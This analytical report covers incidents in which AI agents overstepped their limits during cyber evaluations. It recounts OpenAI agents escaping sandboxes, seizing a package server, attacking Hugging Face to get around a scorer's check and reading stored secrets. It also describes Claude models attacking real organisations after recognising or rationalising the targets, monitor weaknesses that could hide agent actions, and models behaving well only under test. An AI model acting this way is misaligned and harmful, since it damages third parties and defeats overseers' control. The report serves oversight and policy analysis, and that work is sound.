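| 26 May | Agents used the package server to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the scans to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage of the package server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
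| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after the tests resumed | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It did not know who was responsible |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

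The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had also gone to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The repair on 5 July failed because it closed only the routes OpenAI knew about. The agents could still reach the package server, and the research model had been training during the weeks when agents were using that server to communicate. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded cheating and probing the environment. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know how significant the message board was.

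The response on 19 July was slow too. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

### What OpenAI restricted, and for how long

OpenAI's restrictions after the intrusion covered all four possible sources of the problem.

| What OpenAI restricted | How |
|---|---|
| Model version | It stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and locked their weights, the numbers a model learns in training |
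| Tools | It removed the shared package server from the research environment |
| Environment | It blocked ExploitGym, required stronger sandboxes and at first cut off all outbound network access |
| People | It moved the model's files to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations |

Restricting the model alone wouldn't have been enough, because on 19 July a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator control. Even restricting the right model was difficult. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another saved version they had overlooked.

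OpenAI also paused work on models that hadn't taken part. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for its latest models intended for release. According to the announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

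OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A similar limit on the alert of 19 July would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

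OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff had also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the new rule for acting on alerts may matter as much as the monitor.

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, so it began around 20 September. AsiaOne's earlier *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents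 probed US government sites* (2026) suggested a different trigger, placing the decision hours after a 25 September disclosure about agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites, but by then the pause was apparently about five days old.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes, which the company then fixed. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified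 the fixes.

### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The review found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

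Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models didn't have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments, which Irregular ran, were connected to the internet by mistake, as in Irregular's test of OpenAI's models.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the systems were real but continued in all four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

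In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the models. It says their reasoning favoured the conclusion that let them continue, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

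According to the August account, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It added a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

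Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep internet access off by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that every task is solvable, which would have helped with ExploitGym. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model wrongly told that it has no internet access may treat real systems as fake.

The company had argued earlier in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Stopping only the riskier environments fits that position and is less disruptive than stopping all training. This approach works only if the company can tell which environments are risky. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments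 as false alarms.

### Conditions for letting an agent back

A provider could set five conditions for restoring an agent's permissions, though neither company has adopted all five.

First, the provider should find out why the agent made the attempt and why it wasn't stopped. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether agents deceived people, and whether the planned fixes would address the root cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a long time to withhold a useful tool.

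Next, something outside the model must enforce the limit. For the hospital test, the runtime and the network must block connections to the payroll company even if retraining seems to have worked.

The provider should also reproduce the failure and then show that the repair prevents it. Success with the new version means little unless the old version fails the same test, so the provider should keep a locked copy of the old version.

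Independent reviewers should examine the fixes as well as the incident. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the incident but not OpenAI's planned fixes. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that it said were often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions except where it notes them.

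Finally, permissions should return in stages, with a rule for stopping. The agent could start with scans, then run exploits on spare machines, and only later attack live systems. Any attempt to reach an unlisted target would pause that run automatically. If a person confirmed that the agent was at fault, the provider would withdraw exploit work from that model version for all customers. Waiting for confirmation keeps one false alarm from halting hundreds of legitimate tests. Someone who doesn't need the test results should decide when to restart.

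The table compares what the companies reported with these conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's long-horizon model, by 20 July | OpenAI's frontier training, by 23 October | Anthropic's evaluations and training, by 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause identified | Partly: persistence and poor memory for instructions | Partly: a configuration error explains the access, but not why the model used it | Partly: open internet access found, model behaviour still under study |
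| Limit enforced outside the model | Partly: a monitor can pause sessions, but users can resume them | Met: internet access blocked | Met where work resumed with a blocking classifier |
| Failure reproduced, then prevented | Partly: replays caught more bad actions but missed some | Partly: agents escaped in tests and OpenAI fixed the flaws, but published no failure rates after the fixes | Partly: a specially trained model misbehaved in simulations, but this did not repeat the original failures |
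| Independent review | Not reported | Partly: outsiders found weaknesses but had not verified the fixes | Planned |
| Staged return with a stopping rule | Partly: limited access, but no stated threshold for another pause | Partly: a 30-minute rule for alerts, but no stages described | Partly: high-risk work returned last, but no stated threshold for another general pause |

"Met" here means only that the company reported meeting the condition. The lack of independent checks is the most serious gap, because OpenAI had also believed that its package server was safe to use again on 7 July.

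### Why a clean test proves little

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that has not been fixed exceeds its permissions in 5% of the jobs it thinks are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises no tests, it has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 of them without a breach (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it recognises 90% of them, its breach rate in testing falls to 0.5%, and its chance of completing all 100 without a breach rises to about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰).

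Suppose that a repaired agent never breaks its limits, and that we start with even odds that the repair worked. After 100 clean tests, we could be about 99% confident in the repair if the agent recognised none of them as tests, but only 62% confident if it recognised nine in ten.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model's belief about its surroundings can also have the opposite effect. Mythos 5 did something in what it believed was a simulation that it had said would be wrong on the real internet, while the unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A test that looks artificial could therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. These were isolated incidents without a controlled comparison, so they don't show which effect is more common.

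The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's best evidence about causes. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that the public models are safe. Another AI model generated all the tool results, and a model that noticed this might have behaved differently on a real network.

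Tests can miss rare failures even if the agent never recognises that it is being tested. An agent that breaks its limits once in 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and 20,000 runs of such an agent would produce about 20 breaches.

Providers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by replaying real jobs, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model. With the hospital's consent, the testing firm could also set up a harmless decoy machine on the real network that the agent isn't allowed to use, leave a working password for it there, and see whether the agent logs in during an ordinary job. If it did, the provider would learn that the agent still exceeds its permissions, without any harm to the payroll company.

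## Do stricter tiers deter violations?

Even if the penetration-testing firm finished probation without a breach, the provider would learn little about deterrence, which is a fall in violations because people expect consequences. The firm's runtime may have blocked every forbidden call. This is incapacitation, where an operator can't break the rule even if it wants to. Or there may have been displacement, where a manager who wanted to attack the payroll company used another provider's model. Strict terms can also discourage risky firms from applying, so that mostly careful ones remain. This selection lowers a tier's violation rate without changing how anyone behaves.

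If a control fails, for example because someone misconfigures the runtime, a deterred firm still has a reason not to attack, but a firm that only the runtime was stopping may attack right away.

Anthropic's September threat report shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its case studies involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have feared losing access to them. But Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker, weaker models were available for the same work, and vetting kept many people away from Mythos. Investigators could also have missed some cases. The company chose the case studies because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate any model's violation rate.

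### When breaking a rule pays

The usual starting point is a condition from Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, which applied economics to lawbreaking. A person violates a rule when

*g* > *pF*,

where *g* is the gain from the violation, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. If the testing firm could save $10,000 by skipping its safety checks and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be at least $100,000 to deter it.

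An AI provider may struggle to impose a penalty that large. It can keep a deposit, suspend an account or end a contract, but a firm that barely uses the service would lose little from any of these. A thief with a stolen key would lose even less, because closing the account mostly hurts its owner.

Becker's condition treats each violation separately and doesn't easily explain how companies respond to environmental rules. *Regulatory dealing*, a paper on US enforcement, reports that firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violators it found and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed an explanation that closely resembles a system of tiers.

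### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, a regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it rarely inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often. A firm caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the strict one. If an inspector later finds the firm complying, it has a chance of moving back.

Suppose complying costs an operator *c* in each period. An operator is inspected with probability *p*₁ in the ordinary group, where there is no fine, and *p*₂ in the strict group, where the fine is *F*. An operator in the strict group that is complying when inspected leaves the group with probability *u*. The operator counts a cost in the next period as β times the same cost today. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are its expected lifetime costs if it starts in the ordinary group and the strict group, respectively.

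An operator in the strict group compares two costs:

Comply: *c* + β[*p*₂*uV*₁ + (1 − *p*₂*u*)*V*₂]

Violate: *p*₂*F* + β*V*₂

Complying costs no more than violating when

*c* ≤ *p*₂*F* + β*p*₂*u*(*V*₂ − *V*₁).

The first term on the right is Becker's expected fine. The second is the value of the chance to leave the strict group, which an operator loses by violating.

To calculate *V*₂ − *V*₁, suppose the operator violates in the ordinary group and complies in the strict one. Then

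*V*₁ = β[*p*₁*V*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)*V*₁]

*V*₂ = *c* + β[*p*₂*uV*₁ + (1 − *p*₂*u*)*V*₂].

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

*V*₂ − *V*₁ = *c* / [1 − β(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂*u*)].

Let *c* = 10, *p*₁ = 0.1, *p*₂ = 0.5, *u* = 0.5 and β = 0.95. The extra lifetime cost of being in the strict group is 10/0.3825, or about 26.1. The chance of leaving is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 26.1, or about 6.2, and the expected fine only has to cover the remaining 3.8 of *c*. Since inspectors check half the time, a fine of about 7.6 is enough, compared with 20 if there were no prospect of leaving.

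The operator still violates in the ordinary group, because complying there would cost 10 and avoid an expected loss of only about 2.5 from a possible demotion. In each period, an operator in the ordinary group has a 10% chance of moving to the strict group, and one in the strict group has a 25% chance of moving back. In the long run the operator spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25) of its time in the strict group, so it complies in about 29% of periods. That is much better than no compliance, given such a small fine, but it is too low for a hospital that needs testers to respect its target list.

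The chance of return, *u*, involves a trade-off, as this table shows for the same example.

| Chance that an inspected complier returns | Extra lifetime cost of the strict group | Fine needed for compliance there | Long-run share of periods in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 51.9 | 15.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 26.1 | 7.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 17% |

When operators can return from the stricter tier more easily, the provider can use a smaller penalty to make them comply there, but they spend less time in that tier. Permanent demotion keeps them there, but only a large fine can make them comply because they can't earn their way back.

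The required fine also depends on the operator's patience. If the operator counts next period's costs at only half their value (β = 0.5), the fine must be about 16.3 instead of 7.6. A larger temptation also requires a larger fine, about 76 if complying means giving up a gain of 100. Earned return is therefore better suited to repeated, modest temptations, such as skipping an approval, than to a single attack that could make someone rich.

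### Making demotion costly enough to matter in advance

In Harrington's model, a firm that always complies pays *c* in either group and loses nothing by moving to the strict one, so the threat of that move gives no firm a reason to comply in the ordinary group. A demoted AI operator, however, also loses permissions or faces closer monitoring. If this lowers its payoff by *k* per period, demotion lowers a complying operator's total payoff by *k*/[1 − β(1 − *p*₂*u*)], or about 3.5*k* in the example.

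The operator will comply in the ordinary group if the expected loss from a demotion, β*p*₁ × 3.5*k*, is at least 10. That requires *k* to be about 30, or three times the cost of complying. If the chance of inspection in the ordinary group were 0.5, *k* would only have to be about 6, but the strict group would then also need a fine of 10. Inspecting ordinary members more often can therefore replace much of the severity.

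A more severe demotion also does more harm when the provider demotes an operator by mistake. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, discuss a model by Joseph Greenberg that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. Adding this group can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up there. For example, an honest operator with a 1% chance of a wrongful finding each month would have a 70% chance of at least one within ten years. A provider whose findings are sometimes wrong should therefore give demoted operators a way back.

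Harrington's conclusions also depend on what the regulator knows. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that those conclusions don't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator is uncertain of their compliance costs. AI providers are in this position because they seldom know how much an operator would gain from breaking a rule. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for high compliance despite low fines, which is that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that Harrington's mechanism is at work.

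### A laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan tested the two-group model on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 choices between complying at a known cost and violating. Students in the ordinary group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance that a student in the strict group would return to the ordinary group after an inspection found them complying.

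In the most relevant case, complying cost 200, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150. When the chance of return was 10%, the model predicted that everyone in the strict group would violate, but only 49% of choices there were violations. When the chance was 90%, it predicted that nobody would violate, but 37% of choices were violations. The violation rate therefore fell as the model predicted, but by 12 percentage points instead of 100.

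In the ordinary group, 89% of choices were violations when the chance of return was 90%. This is close to the prediction and confirms the model's biggest drawback, that operators in this group take advantage of being lightly watched.

The students mostly made the more profitable choice more often as its advantage grew, instead of switching completely at a threshold. A provider that charged exactly the calculated minimum fine of 7.6 would probably see many violations, since operators would gain almost nothing by complying. The students also played for a median of $12.75 in about 45 minutes and had no clients or reputation to protect. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to a chance of earning their way back, but a company's response could be larger or smaller.

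### When a new account is cheap

The strict group has less effect if an operator can leave it by opening another account. In the worked example, a new account that starts in the ordinary group saves the operator about 26.1, so the operator re-registers if an account costs less than that. At a price of 5, the operator would buy a new account about once every ten periods and never comply.

An operator who moves to a new account after a demotion can appear to have been deterred, because the demoted account becomes inactive and the provider records one violation and no repeat. The provider would learn that the operator had carried on only by linking the two accounts. The earlier cases of account networks and resold access suggest that many accounts cost little to replace.

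*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how the ability to change names weakens punishment in online communities. In its model, players are repeatedly paired at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see each name's history. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

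Making newcomers "pay their dues" can solve much of the problem. Newcomers are expected to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Anyone who abandons a name with a bad reputation becomes a newcomer again, which removes the profit from cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than this one. When a share α of players leaves each round, the dues reduce the total benefit by about α/(2 − α) of its maximum, or about 5% if a tenth of players leave. Much of this loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

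An AI provider can apply the same idea by starting every new account in a closely watched tier. A demoted operator then gains nothing by re-registering, because the new account starts under the same restrictions. Honest newcomers face these restrictions for a while too, but the provider can keep that period short if identity checks already make new accounts hard to create.

An entry fee could also work, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it may keep poorer people out and still be too small to deter the richest. For example, a $2,000 deposit would exclude many independent researchers without deterring a state-backed hacking group.

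Their preferred solution is an identifier each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and then signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other members know the person can't get a second identifier but don't learn their name. AI providers could use this for ordinary accounts. It would be less useful for the security tiers, where providers need names anyway, and it wouldn't stop people from renting out their accounts. Organisations would need a different rule, because one person can register several companies.

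### Air pollution rules

In US air pollution enforcement, the EPA classes serious or repeat offenders as high priority violators, who then face closer scrutiny and higher fines. One Texas refinery received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release the next year, it was fined twice as much as it had been for similar releases. It lost the status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

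*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that ending the EPA's escalation would increase pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its existing level would require 519% more in fines. Both estimates come from simulations, since the EPA didn't remove the escalation for any group of plants.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) explain their method in a working paper of the same title, revised in 2019. They used seven years of records, with over 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants. Differences in enforcement between regions and industries helped them estimate how much plant operators wanted to avoid fines, inspections and investment. They then simulated what operators would do under other rules.

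The results depend heavily on how much the plants differ. In the working paper, average quarterly damage per plant rose from $1.51 million to $3.97 million when the model allowed plants to have different costs, but only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million when it assumed equal costs. Escalation seems most useful when a regulator can't tell which firms find it expensive to comply, and AI providers face the same problem. Raymond's warning still applies, because these estimates depend on the costs of US industrial plants and don't establish a general rule.

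Harsher escalation added little, as doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by less than 3% in the version with different costs. Blundell and colleagues caution that they lacked detailed pollution data for most observations and had to assume that plants correctly understood how regulators would act.

This is good evidence that escalating enforcement can influence organisations that expect to stay under the same regulator. A refinery can't quickly change regulators the way an anonymous developer might open a new account or switch providers, so the study is more relevant to a large security company with named staff and long contracts. Pollution equipment also keeps working after scrutiny ends, while an AI operator may quickly return to old habits.

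### Probation in Hawaii and elsewhere

HOPE, a probation programme that began in Hawaii in 2004, tested whether quick, certain punishment works better than rare, severe punishment. Its participants had repeatedly broken their probation terms, mostly by using drugs. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, describe how it worked. A judge warned participants that every violation would have a consequence. New participants took random drug tests about six times a month, compared with once a month on ordinary probation. A violation typically led to a hearing within 72 hours and a few days in jail.

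In *Hawaii HOPE*, Bulman reports that 21% of the HOPE group in a one-year randomised trial were arrested again, compared with 47% of the control group. The HOPE group failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the control group, and courts revoked probation for 7% of them, compared with 15%. Hawken and Kleiman report that the severity of the first punishment made no difference to compliance, which would be encouraging for a provider that prefers a three-day suspension to a long ban.

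HOPE didn't repeat that success at four sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment (2016)* found no significant reduction in arrests overall, although drug-related arrests fell at one site. Revocations came sooner at two sites and later at another. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, lists an average of 0.50 new convictions per person under HOPE and 0.3 under ordinary probation, a statistically significant difference.

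Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the result. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, rated implementation as good to excellent. It also found that HOPE cost more than ordinary probation. Ordinary probation differed between the four sites, so one unusually strong comparison group probably doesn't explain the result either. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that other places might not match Hawaii's coordination or its highly trained probation officers.

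The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* reports that 89% of the HOPE group in the replication committed violations, compared with 82% of the control group. The totals were 3,770 and 3,134 violations. The HOPE group probably had more recorded violations partly because its members were tested more often. An AI provider that watched demoted operators more closely could likewise record more violations even if their behaviour had improved.

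Together, the trials give reason to doubt that fast and certain penalties work everywhere. They don't show that such penalties would fail for AI operators, who are mostly running businesses and not struggling with addiction. An AI provider can also suspend access in seconds. But it can't arrest an operator who disappears, as a court can, and it may see only that the account was closed.

### Reputation on online marketplaces

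Online marketplaces resemble AI services more closely because users can leave or change names. Friedman and Resnick cite two early studies of eBay that found negative comments lowered the prices sellers received for at least some kinds of product. Sellers also seemed to care about their records. After a mistake with an order, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

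This suggests that a good record can be valuable enough to protect. But the studies measured prices, not how often sellers cheated, and they didn't test warnings or suspensions. An eBay seller's reputation is also public, while the hospital normally can't see whether an AI provider has demoted its testing firm. A provider could strengthen the incentive to keep a good record by letting approved firms prove their current tier to clients, but an honest firm demoted by mistake would then lose more business.

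Bans were less effective where people could easily change names. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for people with eating disorders that expelled a woman who had invented her illness. She moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was expelled again and joined another. Each ban could look successful to the group that imposed it, even though she had moved to a new group.

### Why counts of bans can't settle the question

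There is much less evidence on AI operators. Anthropic's transparency page includes the number of bans, appeals and reversals, but omits how many banned users returned, how often operators in each tier break the rules, and how similar violators behaved after different penalties. The published rules for OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program don't include this information either. For now, the claim that stricter tiers deter AI operators depends on theory and on evidence from other fields.

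A count of bans can't replace the missing evidence on deterrence because it depends on how many violators there are, how many accounts each one uses and what share of those accounts the provider catches. The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Violators | Accounts per violator | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a stricter tier | 1,000 | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| Half are deterred, and monitoring improves | 500 | 1 | 40% | 200 |
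| Nobody is deterred, and monitoring gets worse | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| Half are deterred, but the rest open more accounts | 500 | 4 | 20% | 400 |

The number of bans is not a reliable measure of deterrence. Bans can stay the same or double when deterrence works, and they fall by half in the case where it fails. Studying the banned accounts more closely, as Anthropic did with 832 of them, still leaves out everyone who stopped, left or avoided detection.

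Individual cases can show who is hard to deter. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Detection delayed this group by little more than the time needed to make a new version, so the threat of a demoted account probably meant little to it. However, Anthropic selected the case for being notable, so we can't infer from it how a typical penetration-testing firm would respond.

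### A trial that could answer it

A provider could test whether stricter tiers deter violations by randomly assigning different warnings or probation terms to low-risk violators. It would enrol operators after a first confirmed breach, if it was minor, such as letting an approved tester share a login with a colleague or running a scan faster than the client allowed. It would exclude stolen accounts, breaches that began with the agent, and any operator that might cause serious harm if it kept its access.

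The provider should randomly assign whole organisations, together with any accounts it has already linked to them, to one of three responses. If it randomised individual accounts instead, an employee who got a warning might repeat it to a colleague in the comparison group.

| Group | What the operator hears | Extra monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice | Which rule it broke and how to fix the problem | None |
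| Specific warning | The same, plus the penalty for another breach | None |
| Earned return | The same as the specific warning, plus 60 days of probation that end only after a clean record | A person reviews a random quarter of sessions after they finish |

All three groups would keep the same permissions, face the same technical blocks and receive the same penalty for another breach. A difference between the first two groups would therefore come from what operators had been told to expect. The third group's extra reviews would take place after each session, so they couldn't stop a breach in progress. The provider would still handle emergencies as usual.

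To avoid the measurement problem in the HOPE replication, the provider would need a separate audit that was equally thorough for everyone. Reviewers could examine a random 10% of sessions from each group without knowing which group they came from. The main result would be the share of organisations in which this audit confirmed another deliberate breach within twelve months. Following them for a year would also show whether violations returned after probation, as Harrington's model predicts.

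The provider should count a breach on any linked account, including accounts opened after the trial began. It would have to search equally hard for links in all three groups. Since some links would be wrong, it should report one result for strong links, such as the same verified person, and another that includes weaker links, such as a shared payment card. It shouldn't close anyone's account because of a weak link alone.

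Displacement is harder to measure. Another provider could check whether the same organisations had broken its rules and report only the total for each group. This would detect some displacement but not attacks that used open-weight models on private computers.

If 20% of the ordinary group and 15% of the other group broke the rules again, the trial would need about 900 organisations per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the audit found only half of these repeat violators, the observed rates would be 10% and 7.5%, and each group would need about 2,000 organisations. A small offensive tier couldn't supply that many violators. The provider could start with ordinary business accounts or run a joint trial with other companies, although the results might not apply to experienced security testers.

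This trial can't measure selection, because everyone in it has already joined. To measure it, a provider could show half of applicants the full probation terms at the start of the application and the other half just before they submit it, so that everyone sees the terms before agreeing to them. If fewer people in the first half continued, the provider could compare the backgrounds of those who continued in each half. That would show whether strict terms discourage mainly risky applicants or mainly small firms with little time for paperwork.

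Before the trial begins, the provider should publish the plan and the main outcome it will measure. An outside group should be able to stop the trial if one of the responses leads to serious breaches. If the trial showed that earned return worked no better than a clear warning, the provider could spare honest firms 60 days of probation and have reviewers focus on more dangerous accounts.

### Why the argument doesn't cover the agent

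The reasoning in this section assumes an operator that expects to want access in the future. The testing firm has clients and contracts to lose, but its agent has no account or income, and the agent's work often ends with the job. The provider can prevent some breaches through incapacitation by withdrawing the agent's exploit tools, but we can't assume that the agent will behave better to keep them.

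An agent might respond to a warning because the warning is part of the text that influences its next action, but it could respond by trying to evade checks instead of following the rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and METR found that they mounted the attack to get around that check.

Researchers could test this separately by giving the same model the same tasks under three instructions. The first would state only the limit, the second would add that someone will review the logs, and the third would also say that the agent will lose its tools in later jobs if it breaches the limit. The technical blocks would have to be identical, and the tasks realistic enough that the model didn't treat them as a test. If the third instruction led to fewer attempted breaches than the second, the stated consequence would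 have changed the model's behaviour. This wouldn't show that the model valued future access, since training might have taught it to be careful when it reads a threat. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment for each new version of the model.

Deterrence can still reduce breaches by agents indirectly, by influencing the people who deploy them. If the testing firm could lose its tier for leaving a network route open, it has a good reason to close the route before the agent finds it. For this to work, the penalty has to depend on things the firm controls, such as its target list and network settings. If the firm lost its tier whenever the model did something unexpected, however careful the firm had been, it would have less reason to pay for precautions.
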